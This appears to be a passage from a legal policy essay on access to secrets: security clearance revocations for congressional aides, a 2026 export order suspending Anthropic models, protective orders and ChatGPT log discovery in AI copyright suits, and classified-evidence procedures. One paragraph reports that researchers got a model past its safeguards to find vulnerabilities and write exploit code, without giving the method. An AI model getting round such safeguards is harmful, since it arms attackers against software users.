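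The injunction gives Zaid little protection. Agencies can still revoke his clearance through their normal procedures for reasons unrelated to the memorandum, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. In January 2026 the government told Judge Ali it would obey the injunction while it appealed, but did not rule out intelligence agencies trying again on new grounds, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. An agency could reach the same result by holding the hearing and writing down a plausible security concern.

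On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit it would drop the law firm appeals, then reversed course within 24 hours, Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* reported. At the argument on May 14, a government lawyer said courts could not review a clearance revocation, whatever the reason for it. The examples, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*, included race, religion and refusing to pay a $1 million bribe. Paul Clement, representing the firms, answered that Trump had sidestepped the 13-step analysis the executive normally conducts.

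Judge Neomi Rao, the only Trump appointee on the three-judge panel, asked whether precedent left the court any room to resolve the clearance dispute. James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group thought the clearance sections gave the government one of its best chances of a partial win, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. Bloomberg Law expected a ruling within weeks. It is quite possible that the firms will keep their access to buildings and contracts while the president regains full discretion over clearances. Zaid's case was still open on July 22, when the Clearinghouse last updated its docket.

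### Has this happened to congressional staff?

The executive has revoked the clearance of at least one congressional aide. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing or leaking intelligence. Press reports identified one of them as Maher Bitar, then national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat and longtime opponent of Trump. Bitar had earlier worked for the House Intelligence Committee and on President Biden's National Security Council. The March memorandum had also named two former House members, Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, who served on the committee that investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

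An aide in this position might find it harder to sue than Zaid did. Zaid is a private lawyer, and the First Amendment strongly protects his work for clients. The Supreme Court gives public employees much less protection for what they say as part of their jobs. If the executive skipped the ordinary process, an aide could still use Ali's point about method. The senator might also argue that the revocation interfered with the Senate's own work, but it is hard to predict how a court would treat that argument.

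Aides also risk becoming suspects in leak investigations because they read classified information as part of their jobs. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that prosecutors investigating leaks during Trump's first term had obtained communications records of two Democratic House members and 43 congressional staff from both parties. The records showed whom people had contacted and when, but not what they said. In most cases the prosecutors picked people because they had seen classified information shortly before it appeared in the press.

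Prosecutors also obtained court orders that stopped phone and technology companies from telling the people whose records were sought. They used general wording in their applications and did not tell the judges that the records belonged to members of Congress or their staff. The inspector general found no evidence that career prosecutors acted from political motives, but warned that the practice could discourage oversight and at least appear to interfere with it. The department has since logged lawmakers' searches in one of its reading rooms.

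A prosecutor could demand a committee investigator's stored prompts from an AI developer, and a court order could stop the developer from warning the committee. The prompts would reveal what the investigator suspected, whereas phone records reveal only who spoke to whom.

### Telling Congress less

The executive can also share less without revoking any clearances. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. News outlets then reported a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The White House responded by announcing limits on what it would share with Congress. Axios reported that officials planned to post less on CAPNET, a network that carries classified material to the Capitol.

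The administration had already postponed briefings for all members of both chambers. Senators got theirs on June 26, without Gabbard, and House members on June 27, several days after the bombing. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, said the administration had no right to stonewall Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, defended the limits as a response to the leak. The White House offered no public proof that the leak had come from Congress, and it can impose this kind of restriction without any. The restriction applies to all readers, however carefully they handle the material, and nobody can appeal it.

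### June 2026: the model goes dark

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers soon got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon alerted the government.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately and relied on the department's power to control exports of technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

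Two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what analysis officials had done before the ban and whether Anthropic's models really differed from other companies' (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). By then the government had given no official explanation. The lawmakers wanted answers by the end of the following week.

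On June 26, the day of that deadline, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access on July 1. Anthropic credits the settlement to two weeks of work with officials and a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It maintains that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the lawmakers' letter made a difference.

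Any congressional office that used Fable lost access for almost three weeks, along with every other user. The Commerce Department had restricted access only for foreigners, but the company could not tell which users were foreign, so everyone lost access. The department did not need to examine anyone's background, need to know or conduct. Between June 26 and June 30, the executive in effect chose which American organizations could use Mythos 5, so a committee investigating the Commerce Department would have needed that department's approval to use it.

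The executive can also get access cut off by threatening the developer. Before June, officials had considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked that company's access and the officials held off, Duncan reported. A developer under similar pressure might drop a congressional user whom officials found troublesome, even without an order.

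### Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain each give a small committee a legal right to secret material, and in return the executive gets more control over who sits on it. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), set up under a 2017 law, has up to eleven members from both houses. The cabinet appoints them on the prime minister's recommendation, after consultation with other parties, and can remove them. All members need a security clearance.

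Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) may see most classified material relevant to its reviews, but the law excludes some categories, including cabinet secrets and the identities of confidential sources. A minister may also withhold certain operational details on national security grounds, but must give reasons. The prime minister can order cuts to a report before Parliament receives it.

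NSICOP members also give up part of their parliamentary immunity. If one of them reveals a secret in a speech to Parliament, prosecutors can use the speech as evidence. Ryan Alford, a law professor, challenged this rule and won at trial, but Ontario's Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2024 and Alford took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada. When NSICOP reported in June 2024 that some parliamentarians had knowingly helped foreign states, the rule kept its members from naming them, even in the House of Commons.

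Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house then votes on the nominees from among its own members. The committee elects its own chair. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling in the post, but another Conservative, Julian Lewis, won it with opposition votes. The party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group, but he kept the chair.

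Only a minister, not an agency head, can refuse to give information to Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports and can delay their publication. Boris Johnson did not clear a report on Russia before the 2019 election, and the committee published it in July 2020. Members are subject to the Official Secrets Act, but the law that governs the committee does not remove the usual legal protection for what they say in Parliament.

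Congress chooses its own intelligence committee members, and the Constitution protects what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that this protection covered both Gravel and an aide who helped with the legislative work. Members are therefore freer than their Canadian counterparts, and an unhappy executive can more easily go after their aides' clearances than the members themselves. I prefer the American appointment rules to the British ones, but requiring a minister to take personal responsibility for each refusal is a good idea under either.

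### Who should hold the power?

The executive's best argument is that if an aide leaks a source's name, the agency that recruited the source has to deal with the damage, so the agency should decide whom to trust. Clearance decisions also rest on hints and probabilities that a judge cannot easily weigh, and a hearing on them might expose the secret. In its February 2026 brief in Zaid's case, the Justice Department argued that the Constitution gives these decisions to the executive and that judges may not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). The case for letting the executive act quickly is even stronger with AI, because a dangerous flaw in a public model could do harm before a court held a hearing.

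Courts are still receptive to the executive's national security arguments. In September 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

Civil liberties groups objected in a joint brief supporting Zaid that none of this requires immunity for retaliation, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). A judge can ask whether an agency followed its own procedure, and whether it acted against someone because of their clients, without deciding how risky that person is. Under the government's position, courts could not review a revocation made for refusing a bribe, so they also could not review one made because an aide asked good questions at a hearing.

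The objection is more persuasive for overseers, because the official who judges their trustworthiness may be the one they are investigating. Congress could act before the courts settle the matter, since Blackmun's qualification leaves room for a statute giving congressional aides an independent review of clearance decisions. A president would probably challenge it. Such a statute would not have kept Fable running in June 2026. Congress would have to change the export control law to prevent a shutdown like that.

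## How does a protective order let opponents examine each other's secrets?

A protective order lets each side in a lawsuit read the other's secrets on terms that a judge enforces. The readers do not need security clearances, and the owner of a secret cannot exclude them unilaterally. Judges have long signed such orders in disputes over patents and software. In the current copyright cases against AI companies, the orders cover internal emails, source code and millions of conversations with ChatGPT.

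### Why a company has to hand over its secrets

During discovery, a stage before a federal trial, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), the material must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt. If a company refuses a proper request, the judge can order it to comply. If it still refuses, the judge can fine it, treat disputed facts as proved against it, or decide the case for the other side.

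Under Rule 26(c), a company that shows good cause can ask the judge to keep a trade secret out of the case or to allow its disclosure "only in a specified way". The second option weakens a developer's usual objection, that rivals will exploit the document, if the order keeps the document away from them.

Opposing lawyers usually write the terms of a protective order together, and the judge signs it. The lawyers have good reason to cooperate because each side will probably have to hand over its own secrets.

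### The terms of a typical order

A group of authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of books to train AI. The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, governs how the two sides share documents. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery disputes in the case, signed it in March 2025. Whoever produces a document chooses its label, which determines who on the other side may read it.

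| Label | What it covers | Who may read it on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c) | Outside lawyers; experts; officers and employees who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Extremely sensitive material that could cause serious harm if disclosed | Outside lawyers; designated in-house lawyers; screened experts |
| Outside counsel's eyes only | Agreements with third parties, and the negotiations over them | Outside lawyers; screened experts |
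| Source code | Code, formulas and engineering specifications that could cause the same serious harm | Outside lawyers; up to three screened outside experts |

The judge and court staff may read everything. Experts and designated in-house lawyers must first sign a statement that they have read the order and will obey it. The lawyers who gave them access keep the signed statements and later hand them to the other side.

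Experts get the closest check. Before showing an expert anything above the Confidential level, the side that hired the expert must investigate the expert's past, present and expected work for any "direct competitor" of the owner. The order defines a direct competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. If the expert passes, that side's lawyers sign a declaration and do not have to name the expert. If the expert fails, they must give the owner the expert's name and a written explanation. The owner then has 10 days to ask the judge to block the disclosure. If the owner does not, the expert may read the files.

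Anyone who receives material under a protective order may use it only to pursue, defend or settle the lawsuit in which it was disclosed. If someone in another case subpoenas it, the recipient must alert the owner, who can ask the other court to protect it.

Either side can challenge a label at any time. The lawyers must discuss the challenge within seven days, and if they cannot agree, the judge decides. A labeled document may also become public once somebody files it in court. The owner then has five business days to justify sealing it, and the judge may refuse.

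After the case and all appeals end, recipients have 60 days to return or destroy the material and certify in writing that they did. Lawyers may keep archival copies of court papers and their own work, but the order still covers those copies. Anyone who willfully breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

Source code often has its own rules. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the owner of the New York Post are suing Perplexity, an AI search company. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Source Code Protocol* (2026) allows up to six outside experts to read a party's code on computers with no network connection. The experts show photo identification and sign a log each time they enter and leave. They may take notes but not copy code into them, and lawyers for the code's owner may not read the notes or listen to the experts'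 conversations.

Perplexity can therefore find out who looked at its code and when, but not what they suspected. An investigator who queries a less-restricted model through a trusted access program lacks this privacy, because the developer keeps the questions by default.

### Keeping readers out of competing work

People cannot forget what they read after returning a document, so courts ask whether a proposed reader helps make competitive decisions, such as setting prices or designing products. In 1984 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, held in *U.S. Steel v. United States* that judges should ask this about each in-house lawyer rather than automatically exclude them all.

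The newspapers suing OpenAI and Microsoft, including The New York Times and the Daily News, have a separate order that applies this test. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each side name up to five in-house lawyers to read attorneys'-eyes-only material. None of these lawyers may have a role in which they could use the material for "Competitive or Editorial Decision-Making". That term covers pricing, product design, research, licensing, publishing and editing, but not legal advice about the litigation.

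The parties also negotiated exceptions. The Times's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, and three colleagues may read Microsoft's attorneys'-eyes-only documents if they sign the undertaking and the documents don't concern licensing. This exception doesn't cover OpenAI's documents. A publisher makes business and editorial decisions, so Microsoft seems to have judged the risk acceptable for these four people and these documents.

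Other restrictions outlast the lawsuit. In patent cases, a lawyer who has read an opponent's technical secrets is often barred from helping to write patent applications in the same field for a set period, commonly two years after the case ends. The Perplexity protocol goes further by requiring every expert and outside lawyer who saw the code to certify that they will not use any knowledge gained from it in "any future work or endeavor". A breach of this promise would be hard to prove. Judge Katherine Polk Failla noted on the protocol that the court would keep jurisdiction over its terms only while the lawsuit lasted, so the court's supervision ends just as the promise about future work becomes important.

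A strict rule about competitors can also leave one side without a good expert, because many people who understand large AI systems have worked for companies that build them. The newspapers hired Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who was also working for the AI company Theodora AI, and OpenAI tried to keep its confidential documents from him. On April 1, 2025, Wang ruled against OpenAI because it had not shown that Theodora AI was a "meaningful competitor", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025).

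Theodora AI would probably count as a direct competitor under the authors' order, but that status only lets the owner object. Wang made OpenAI show that the rivalry was real. Without that burden, a developer could disqualify most useful experts by pointing to any AI company on their résumés.

### Twenty million conversations

In May 2024 the newspapers asked OpenAI for ChatGPT's logs, the stored record of users' conversations, that related to their content. They wanted the logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI answered that it stores old conversations in a compressed form and cannot search the text without decompressing it. In 2025 the newspapers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million.

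OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations about the newspapers' work, but the newspapers wanted all 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. Wang found that OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy would still be at risk with those details removed and the existing protective order in place. Wang also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a complete sample of five million records.

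OpenAI (2025) asked Stein to overturn the order. The newspapers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to matter, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI added that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the California judge never had to weigh users' privacy.

OpenAI also argued that neither a protective order nor de-identification was enough. In *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an insider trading case from 2010, the federal appeals court in New York held that a protective order did not justify disclosing thousands of wiretapped conversations without first picking out the relevant ones. On de-identification, OpenAI noted that after AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymous users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them.

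OpenAI (2025) wrote in a December filing that, while Stein considered the objection, Wang extended the order to give the authors the same logs and refused to pause it. Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that this left Wang's rejection of the search proposal in place.

According to the National Law Review, Wang had relied on three safeguards: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification and the protective order. Wang had also reasoned that conversations without the newspapers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's main defense, fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that Stein found the wiretap case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily disclosed"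 their conversations to OpenAI.

Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is the weakest part of the reasoning. People who asked ChatGPT about a divorce or their immigration status chose to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. The combination of safeguards is more convincing. AOL released its data publicly, while only the Times's lawyers and expert analysts may see these logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Attorneys interviewed for that article thought there was almost no risk that those lawyers and analysts would try to identify anyone.

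OpenAI's strongest argument was that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant to copying. But the newspapers also need to know what people use ChatGPT for when it isn't copying articles, because those uses affect whether it replaces a newspaper. And if OpenAI had run the searches itself, its opponents would have had to trust the results.

OpenAI lost the dispute over disclosure and complied, but it still controlled how the readers worked. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes "tight access controls" meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

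### The order for 88 million more

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. OpenAI had generated them before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They may be better evidence of copying than later logs.

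Wang told the parties to agree on how to de-identify the new logs, following the rulings on the first 20 million. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the parties would discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference that Friday.

Wang also criticized the employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf. The employee was not properly prepared, and a pattern of objections "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to the order as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Wang did not yet decide whether to penalize the company.

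In July the newspapers moved for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI already had large collections of de-identified, searchable logs and that, by misdescribing them, it forced the newspapers and the court to accept the sample of 20 million logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

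Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a judge can order a company to produce only what the judge knows it has, and much of that knowledge comes from the company. A court-appointed expert who wanted to examine a developer's models would face the same problem and would need an independent way to learn which versions exist.

### How this differs from a clearance

Unlike a security clearance, which can follow a person from one job to the next, access under a protective order covers one lawsuit's files and ends with the lawsuit. But a protective order gives the owner of the secret much less power over the reader than a clearance does. An agency can revoke an aide's clearance with little interference from the courts, while OpenAI had to persuade a judge that Baeza-Yates was a threat and failed to do so.

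Under a protective order, delay also favors the person seeking access. A congressional aide sees nothing until the clearance comes through, but under the order in the authors' case, an expert with ties to a competitor gets access after 10 days unless the owner files a motion. If OpenAI later disliked an expert's questions, it would have to go back to the judge to end that access, whereas a developer can close a trusted access account without going to a judge.

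A judge can change terms both sides support. Judge Failla wrote on the Perplexity protocol that it does not bind the court or its staff and that the court can modify it at any time.

This kind of access requires a lawsuit. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but investigating a developer does not entitle it to discovery under Rule 26. If one of the newspapers' lawyers found evidence that OpenAI had misled Congress about a model's safety, the ban on other uses would prevent the lawyer from giving it to the committee unless OpenAI agreed, the judge changed the order or the evidence became public.

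### Cost, excessive labels and public secrecy

O'Brien and Noveck found from the Times's financial disclosures that it has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. Only part of that went to disputes over access, but the dispute over logs was long, with about 20 months between the newspapers' first request and Stein's ruling.

Even an agreed procedure can be expensive. The Perplexity protocol puts Perplexity's code in a San Francisco law office, although the newspapers' lawyers work mainly in New York and Washington. Reviewers must give ten days' notice before the first visit and can normally come only on weekdays between nine and five. A large newspaper can pay for this, but a small one might have to abandon a good claim. If a court appointed its own expert to do similar work, it would have to decide who pays.

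Excessive labeling is harder to measure. The owner picks the label and has good reason to pick a high one, while opponents have to identify each document they want to challenge and then argue about it. To limit this, the order says an owner may label only the harmful portions of a document, must prepare a redacted copy for future public use, and must withdraw mistaken labels. But it sets no specific penalty for labeling too much, so a company that does so mainly risks having to withdraw the label.

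The public can end up knowing very little about the evidence. The newspapers based their sanctions motion on testimony from an OpenAI employee, but most of that testimony was missing from the public court papers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Readers could see that the Times's lawyer had accused OpenAI of lying, but they could not see most of the evidence for the accusation.

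This secrecy can weaken as a case approaches a decision. In September 2026 the court unsealed internal OpenAI and Microsoft records, almost three years after the Times sued. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". His statement bears directly on whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, and the parties' lawyers could use it in the case before the public knew it existed.

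Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and were still waiting for a decision in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). More records may become public before Stein rules. If the parties settle first, much of what the lawyers and experts learned could stay secret permanently.

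## Who examines evidence that one side is not allowed to see?

A court can let the excluded side's own lawyer read the evidence, give it to someone neutral, or appoint another lawyer to argue for that side. In a commercial lawsuit, the owner of a secret mostly fears that a competitor will learn it, so the other side's outside lawyers can usually read it. A government may object even to a lawyer seeing its secrets, and it is often the opposing party in the case.

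| Examiner | Who picks the examiner | Whom the examiner serves | What the excluded party can still contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared defense lawyer | The defendant, or the court for those who cannot pay; the Justice Department decides on the clearance | The defendant | The whole case, though sometimes without knowing what the secret evidence is |
| Special master | The judge, often from names the parties suggest | The court | Each recommendation, before the judge |
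| Court-appointed expert | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The court | The findings, by questioning the expert under oath |
| Surveillance-court adviser | The surveillance court | The court | Nothing at the time; the evidence later, if prosecutors use it |
| British special advocate | The attorney general; the person may state a preference | The person's interests, but not as a client | Whatever the government has to disclose |

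### A cleared lawyer for the defense

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with "greymail", a defendant's threat to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. The act covers only criminal cases, but judges follow similar steps in civil ones. Reagan (2013), in *Keeping Government Secrets*, explains the procedure for judges. It has five main steps:

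1. Prosecutors ask for a protective order, and the judge must issue one. Defense lawyers normally need clearances before they see anything classified.
2. Prosecutors may ask to delete classified passages from the documents they hand over, replace a document with a summary, or admit the fact that it would tend to prove. The judge may consider this request without the defense.
3. The defense gives written notice of any secrets it expects to reveal. If it does not, the judge can exclude them.
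4. The judge holds a hearing on what the defense may use, and closes it if the attorney general certifies that an open one might expose secrets. Prosecutors can again offer a summary or an admission. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the indictment, but may instead drop particular charges, decide an issue against the government or strike a witness's testimony. The government can appeal first.

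The fifth step is the most important because it lets the judge make the executive choose between keeping a document secret and continuing the prosecution, even though the judge cannot declassify the document or overrule the decision to classify it. The secrecy therefore does not disadvantage the defendant, at least when the judge correctly identifies what the defense needs.

A private lawyer usually needs a federal employer or contractor as a sponsor to apply for a clearance. The act makes an exception for defense lawyers, as ClearanceJobs explained after the judge in Donald Trump's Florida criminal case told his lawyers to start the clearance process. The executive branch still decides who gets a clearance, so it has some influence over a defendant's choice of lawyer.

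Even a lawyer with a security clearance may have to keep the evidence from the client. Judges have imposed this restriction in terrorism cases, including the prosecution of Zacarias Moussaoui over the September 11 attacks. The lawyer can check a report of a secret meeting for contradictions, but cannot show it to the client, who may know that the meeting never happened.

The defendant has stronger rights at trial. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a judge had wrongly let a jury see a small amount of classified evidence while keeping it from the defendant, Ahmed Omar Abu Ali. The court upheld the conviction anyway because it considered the error harmless.

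At the second step, prosecutors can also keep material from the defense lawyer. The judge must then work out what would help the defense without hearing from the defense team, and even a careful judge can miss the importance of a date or a name. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, described its role in such a case as "in essence standby counsel for the defendants".

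Some judges have found ways to reduce this problem. In the prosecution of Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, the judge made the government explain why even cleared lawyers could not see each item. The judge also let the defense describe its needs in private, so prosecutors would not learn its strategy. In a Chicago case about funding for Hamas, the judge privately heard evidence on the credibility of Israeli witnesses and drew inferences from it only in the defendant's favor.

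The defense can also reveal its plans by asking for a document. During the Iran-Contra prosecution of Admiral John Poindexter, the defense had hundreds of thousands of pages, many with unclear classification markings. It could send the pages it wanted to use to a group of government security officers, who checked the markings without telling prosecutors which pages the defense had picked.

### Why the clerk needs a clearance and the judge does not

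Federal judges appointed for life, like members of Congress, don't need security clearances. Their law clerks do, and so do court reporters under the chief justice's security rules, which Reagan reprints. If judges needed clearances, the executive branch could in effect remove a judge from a case against it by denying the judge a clearance.

A federal appeals court held in 1990 that executive background checks on court staff do not violate the separation of powers, even though the reasoning above would seem to protect law clerks, who help judges read the file and draft the ruling. A judge can ask the executive to speed up a clerk's clearance, or can borrow cleared government employees while waiting, but borrowed staff are a poor solution when the government is a party. Jurors need no clearance, though the judge may warn them not to disclose what they hear.

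The court appoints a classified information security officer to arrange safes and secure rooms, track documents and help people get security clearances. The officer comes from the Justice Department, which also employs the prosecutors. In 2013 the department had nine of these specialists. They are not lawyers, they work in a separate part of the department, and their duty is to the court. They often help the defense too.

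This arrangement is less independent than it could be because the department recommends the officer. But it gives courts expertise they could not easily maintain themselves, and the officer can handle the files without deciding what the defense may argue.

### The privilege teams at Guantanamo

Prisoners at the U.S. naval base in Guantanamo Bay challenged their detention without trial through habeas corpus, which lets a court review whether a detention is legal. Their lawyers needed classified files, and the government worried about what prisoners might tell the lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Protective Order and Procedures for Counsel Access to Detainees* (2008) addressed both problems.

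Lawyers needed a Secret clearance or higher and had to sign an undertaking. They could then read the classified files and take notes in a secure facility that the government paid for. Security staff there could not reveal what the lawyers discussed, read or wrote, except to report a violation or carry out their duties under the order.

Judge Thomas Hogan also presumed that lawyers in most of these cases had a need to know the classified information in one another's cases. The government could challenge that presumption, but only case by case and for good cause. Congressional aides are in a weaker position, because in practice the agency holding a document decides whether they need to know what is in it.

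The order barred lawyers from telling a prisoner classified information unless it had come from that prisoner. The lawyers could ask for permission, but the agency with power to declassify the information decided. The government could also show the judge evidence without showing it to the cleared lawyers, though it normally had to notify them that it had done so.

A privilege team reviewed information from the prisoner. Lawyers had to treat everything a prisoner told them as classified until the team or a court decided otherwise. The team included at least one Defense Department lawyer and at least one intelligence or law enforcement officer, and no member could ever take part in proceedings involving that prisoner. The team had seven business days to review notes in English, 14 for notes in other languages and 20 if it suspected a code.

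The team generally could not share what it read with interrogators or the government's trial lawyers. But it had to tell the base commander about imminent violence, or anything else likely to cause immediate and substantial harm to national security, and the commander could pass that on. The prisoner therefore had to trust some government employees to keep secrets from others, but their promise was part of a court order, and a judge could punish a breach.

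In 2012 the government tried to replace the court's terms for access to lawyers with its own in the case of prisoners whose cases had ended. Judge Royce Lamberth of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the dispute as one over whether the executive or the court protects that access, and ruled for the prisoners. If he had ruled for the government, it would have controlled the terms on which the prisoners it held could prepare a new challenge.

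### Special masters and court-appointed experts

A special master does a defined task for a judge, such as sorting disputed documents. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint one for work the parties agree to, or for matters before or after trial that no available judge can handle effectively and on time. Masters can also hear some issues in trials without a jury, but only in exceptional circumstances or for difficult calculations.

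The parties can propose names and object to the judge's choice. A master must follow roughly the same conflict-of-interest rules as a judge, unless the parties agree to waive them. The master can run hearings, demand evidence and impose some penalties, but can only recommend punishment for contempt. The judge divides the fee between the parties and may charge more to the side that made the appointment necessary. If a party objects to the master's factual findings, the judge decides those facts afresh, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

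The review of documents from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, shows both what the work involves and how weak its legal foundation is. FBI agents searched the property on August 8, 2022, and seized about 13,000 documents, more than 100 of them with classification markings. The government assigned a privilege review team, made up of agents from outside the investigation, to pick out Trump's communications with lawyers. Trump sued to have someone outside the government do it instead.

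Judge Aileen Cannon agreed to appoint a master and temporarily stopped investigators from using the documents. Both sides accepted Raymond Dearie, a senior federal judge from New York who had served on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Choosing him also avoided a clearance problem, since judges like Dearie do not need a security clearance.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Appointing Special Master* (2022) appointed Raymond Dearie to check the FBI's inventory, assess claims of privilege, separate personal papers from presidential records and evaluate requests to return property. Trump's lawyers would sort most of the documents into four categories, according to whether each was personal or presidential and whether they claimed privilege. The government would respond, and Dearie would make recommendations only where the two sides disagreed. Either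 side then had five days to object, and Judge Cannon would decide the disputed point anew. Trump had to pay the full cost of the special master's work.

On September 21 an appeals court let investigators use the classified documents again, and Cannon removed those documents from Dearie's review. Dearie had told the government to swear that its inventory was accurate and Trump's lawyers to state any objections to it. emptywheel's *Just Following Orders* (2022) noted that his instructions for those objections were detailed. Trump had publicly suggested that the FBI planted evidence, so his lawyers would have had to support the claim or abandon it.

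Cannon overruled this part of the plan on September 29. emptywheel's *Aileen Cannon's Calvinball Special Master* (2022) argued that the ruling made Dearie, the special master, "a mere showpiece". That description is harsh, but a master's independence is of limited use when the judge can cancel an inconvenient question.

On December 1, 2022, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ended the review in *Trump v. United States of America*. The three judges held that Cannon had no jurisdiction over the lawsuit. Courts in that region can interfere with a search of this kind only in exceptional cases, above all where the government has shown "callous disregard" for someone's constitutional rights, and Cannon herself had found no compelling evidence of that. Making an exception for Trump would have meant either letting everyone whose property is searched bring the same kind of lawsuit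 or writing a special rule for former presidents.

The appeals court did not criticize Dearie's work. A special master has only the judge's authority, so a good procedure could not make the review lawful. A judge would likewise need a valid lawsuit before appointing someone to examine an AI developer's files.

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint a different kind of neutral, an expert witness. The judge can ask the parties for nominations but need not choose from them. The expert must agree to serve and must tell both sides of any findings. Either side can question the expert before trial, call the expert to testify, cross-examine the expert and present its own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in proportions the judge sets.

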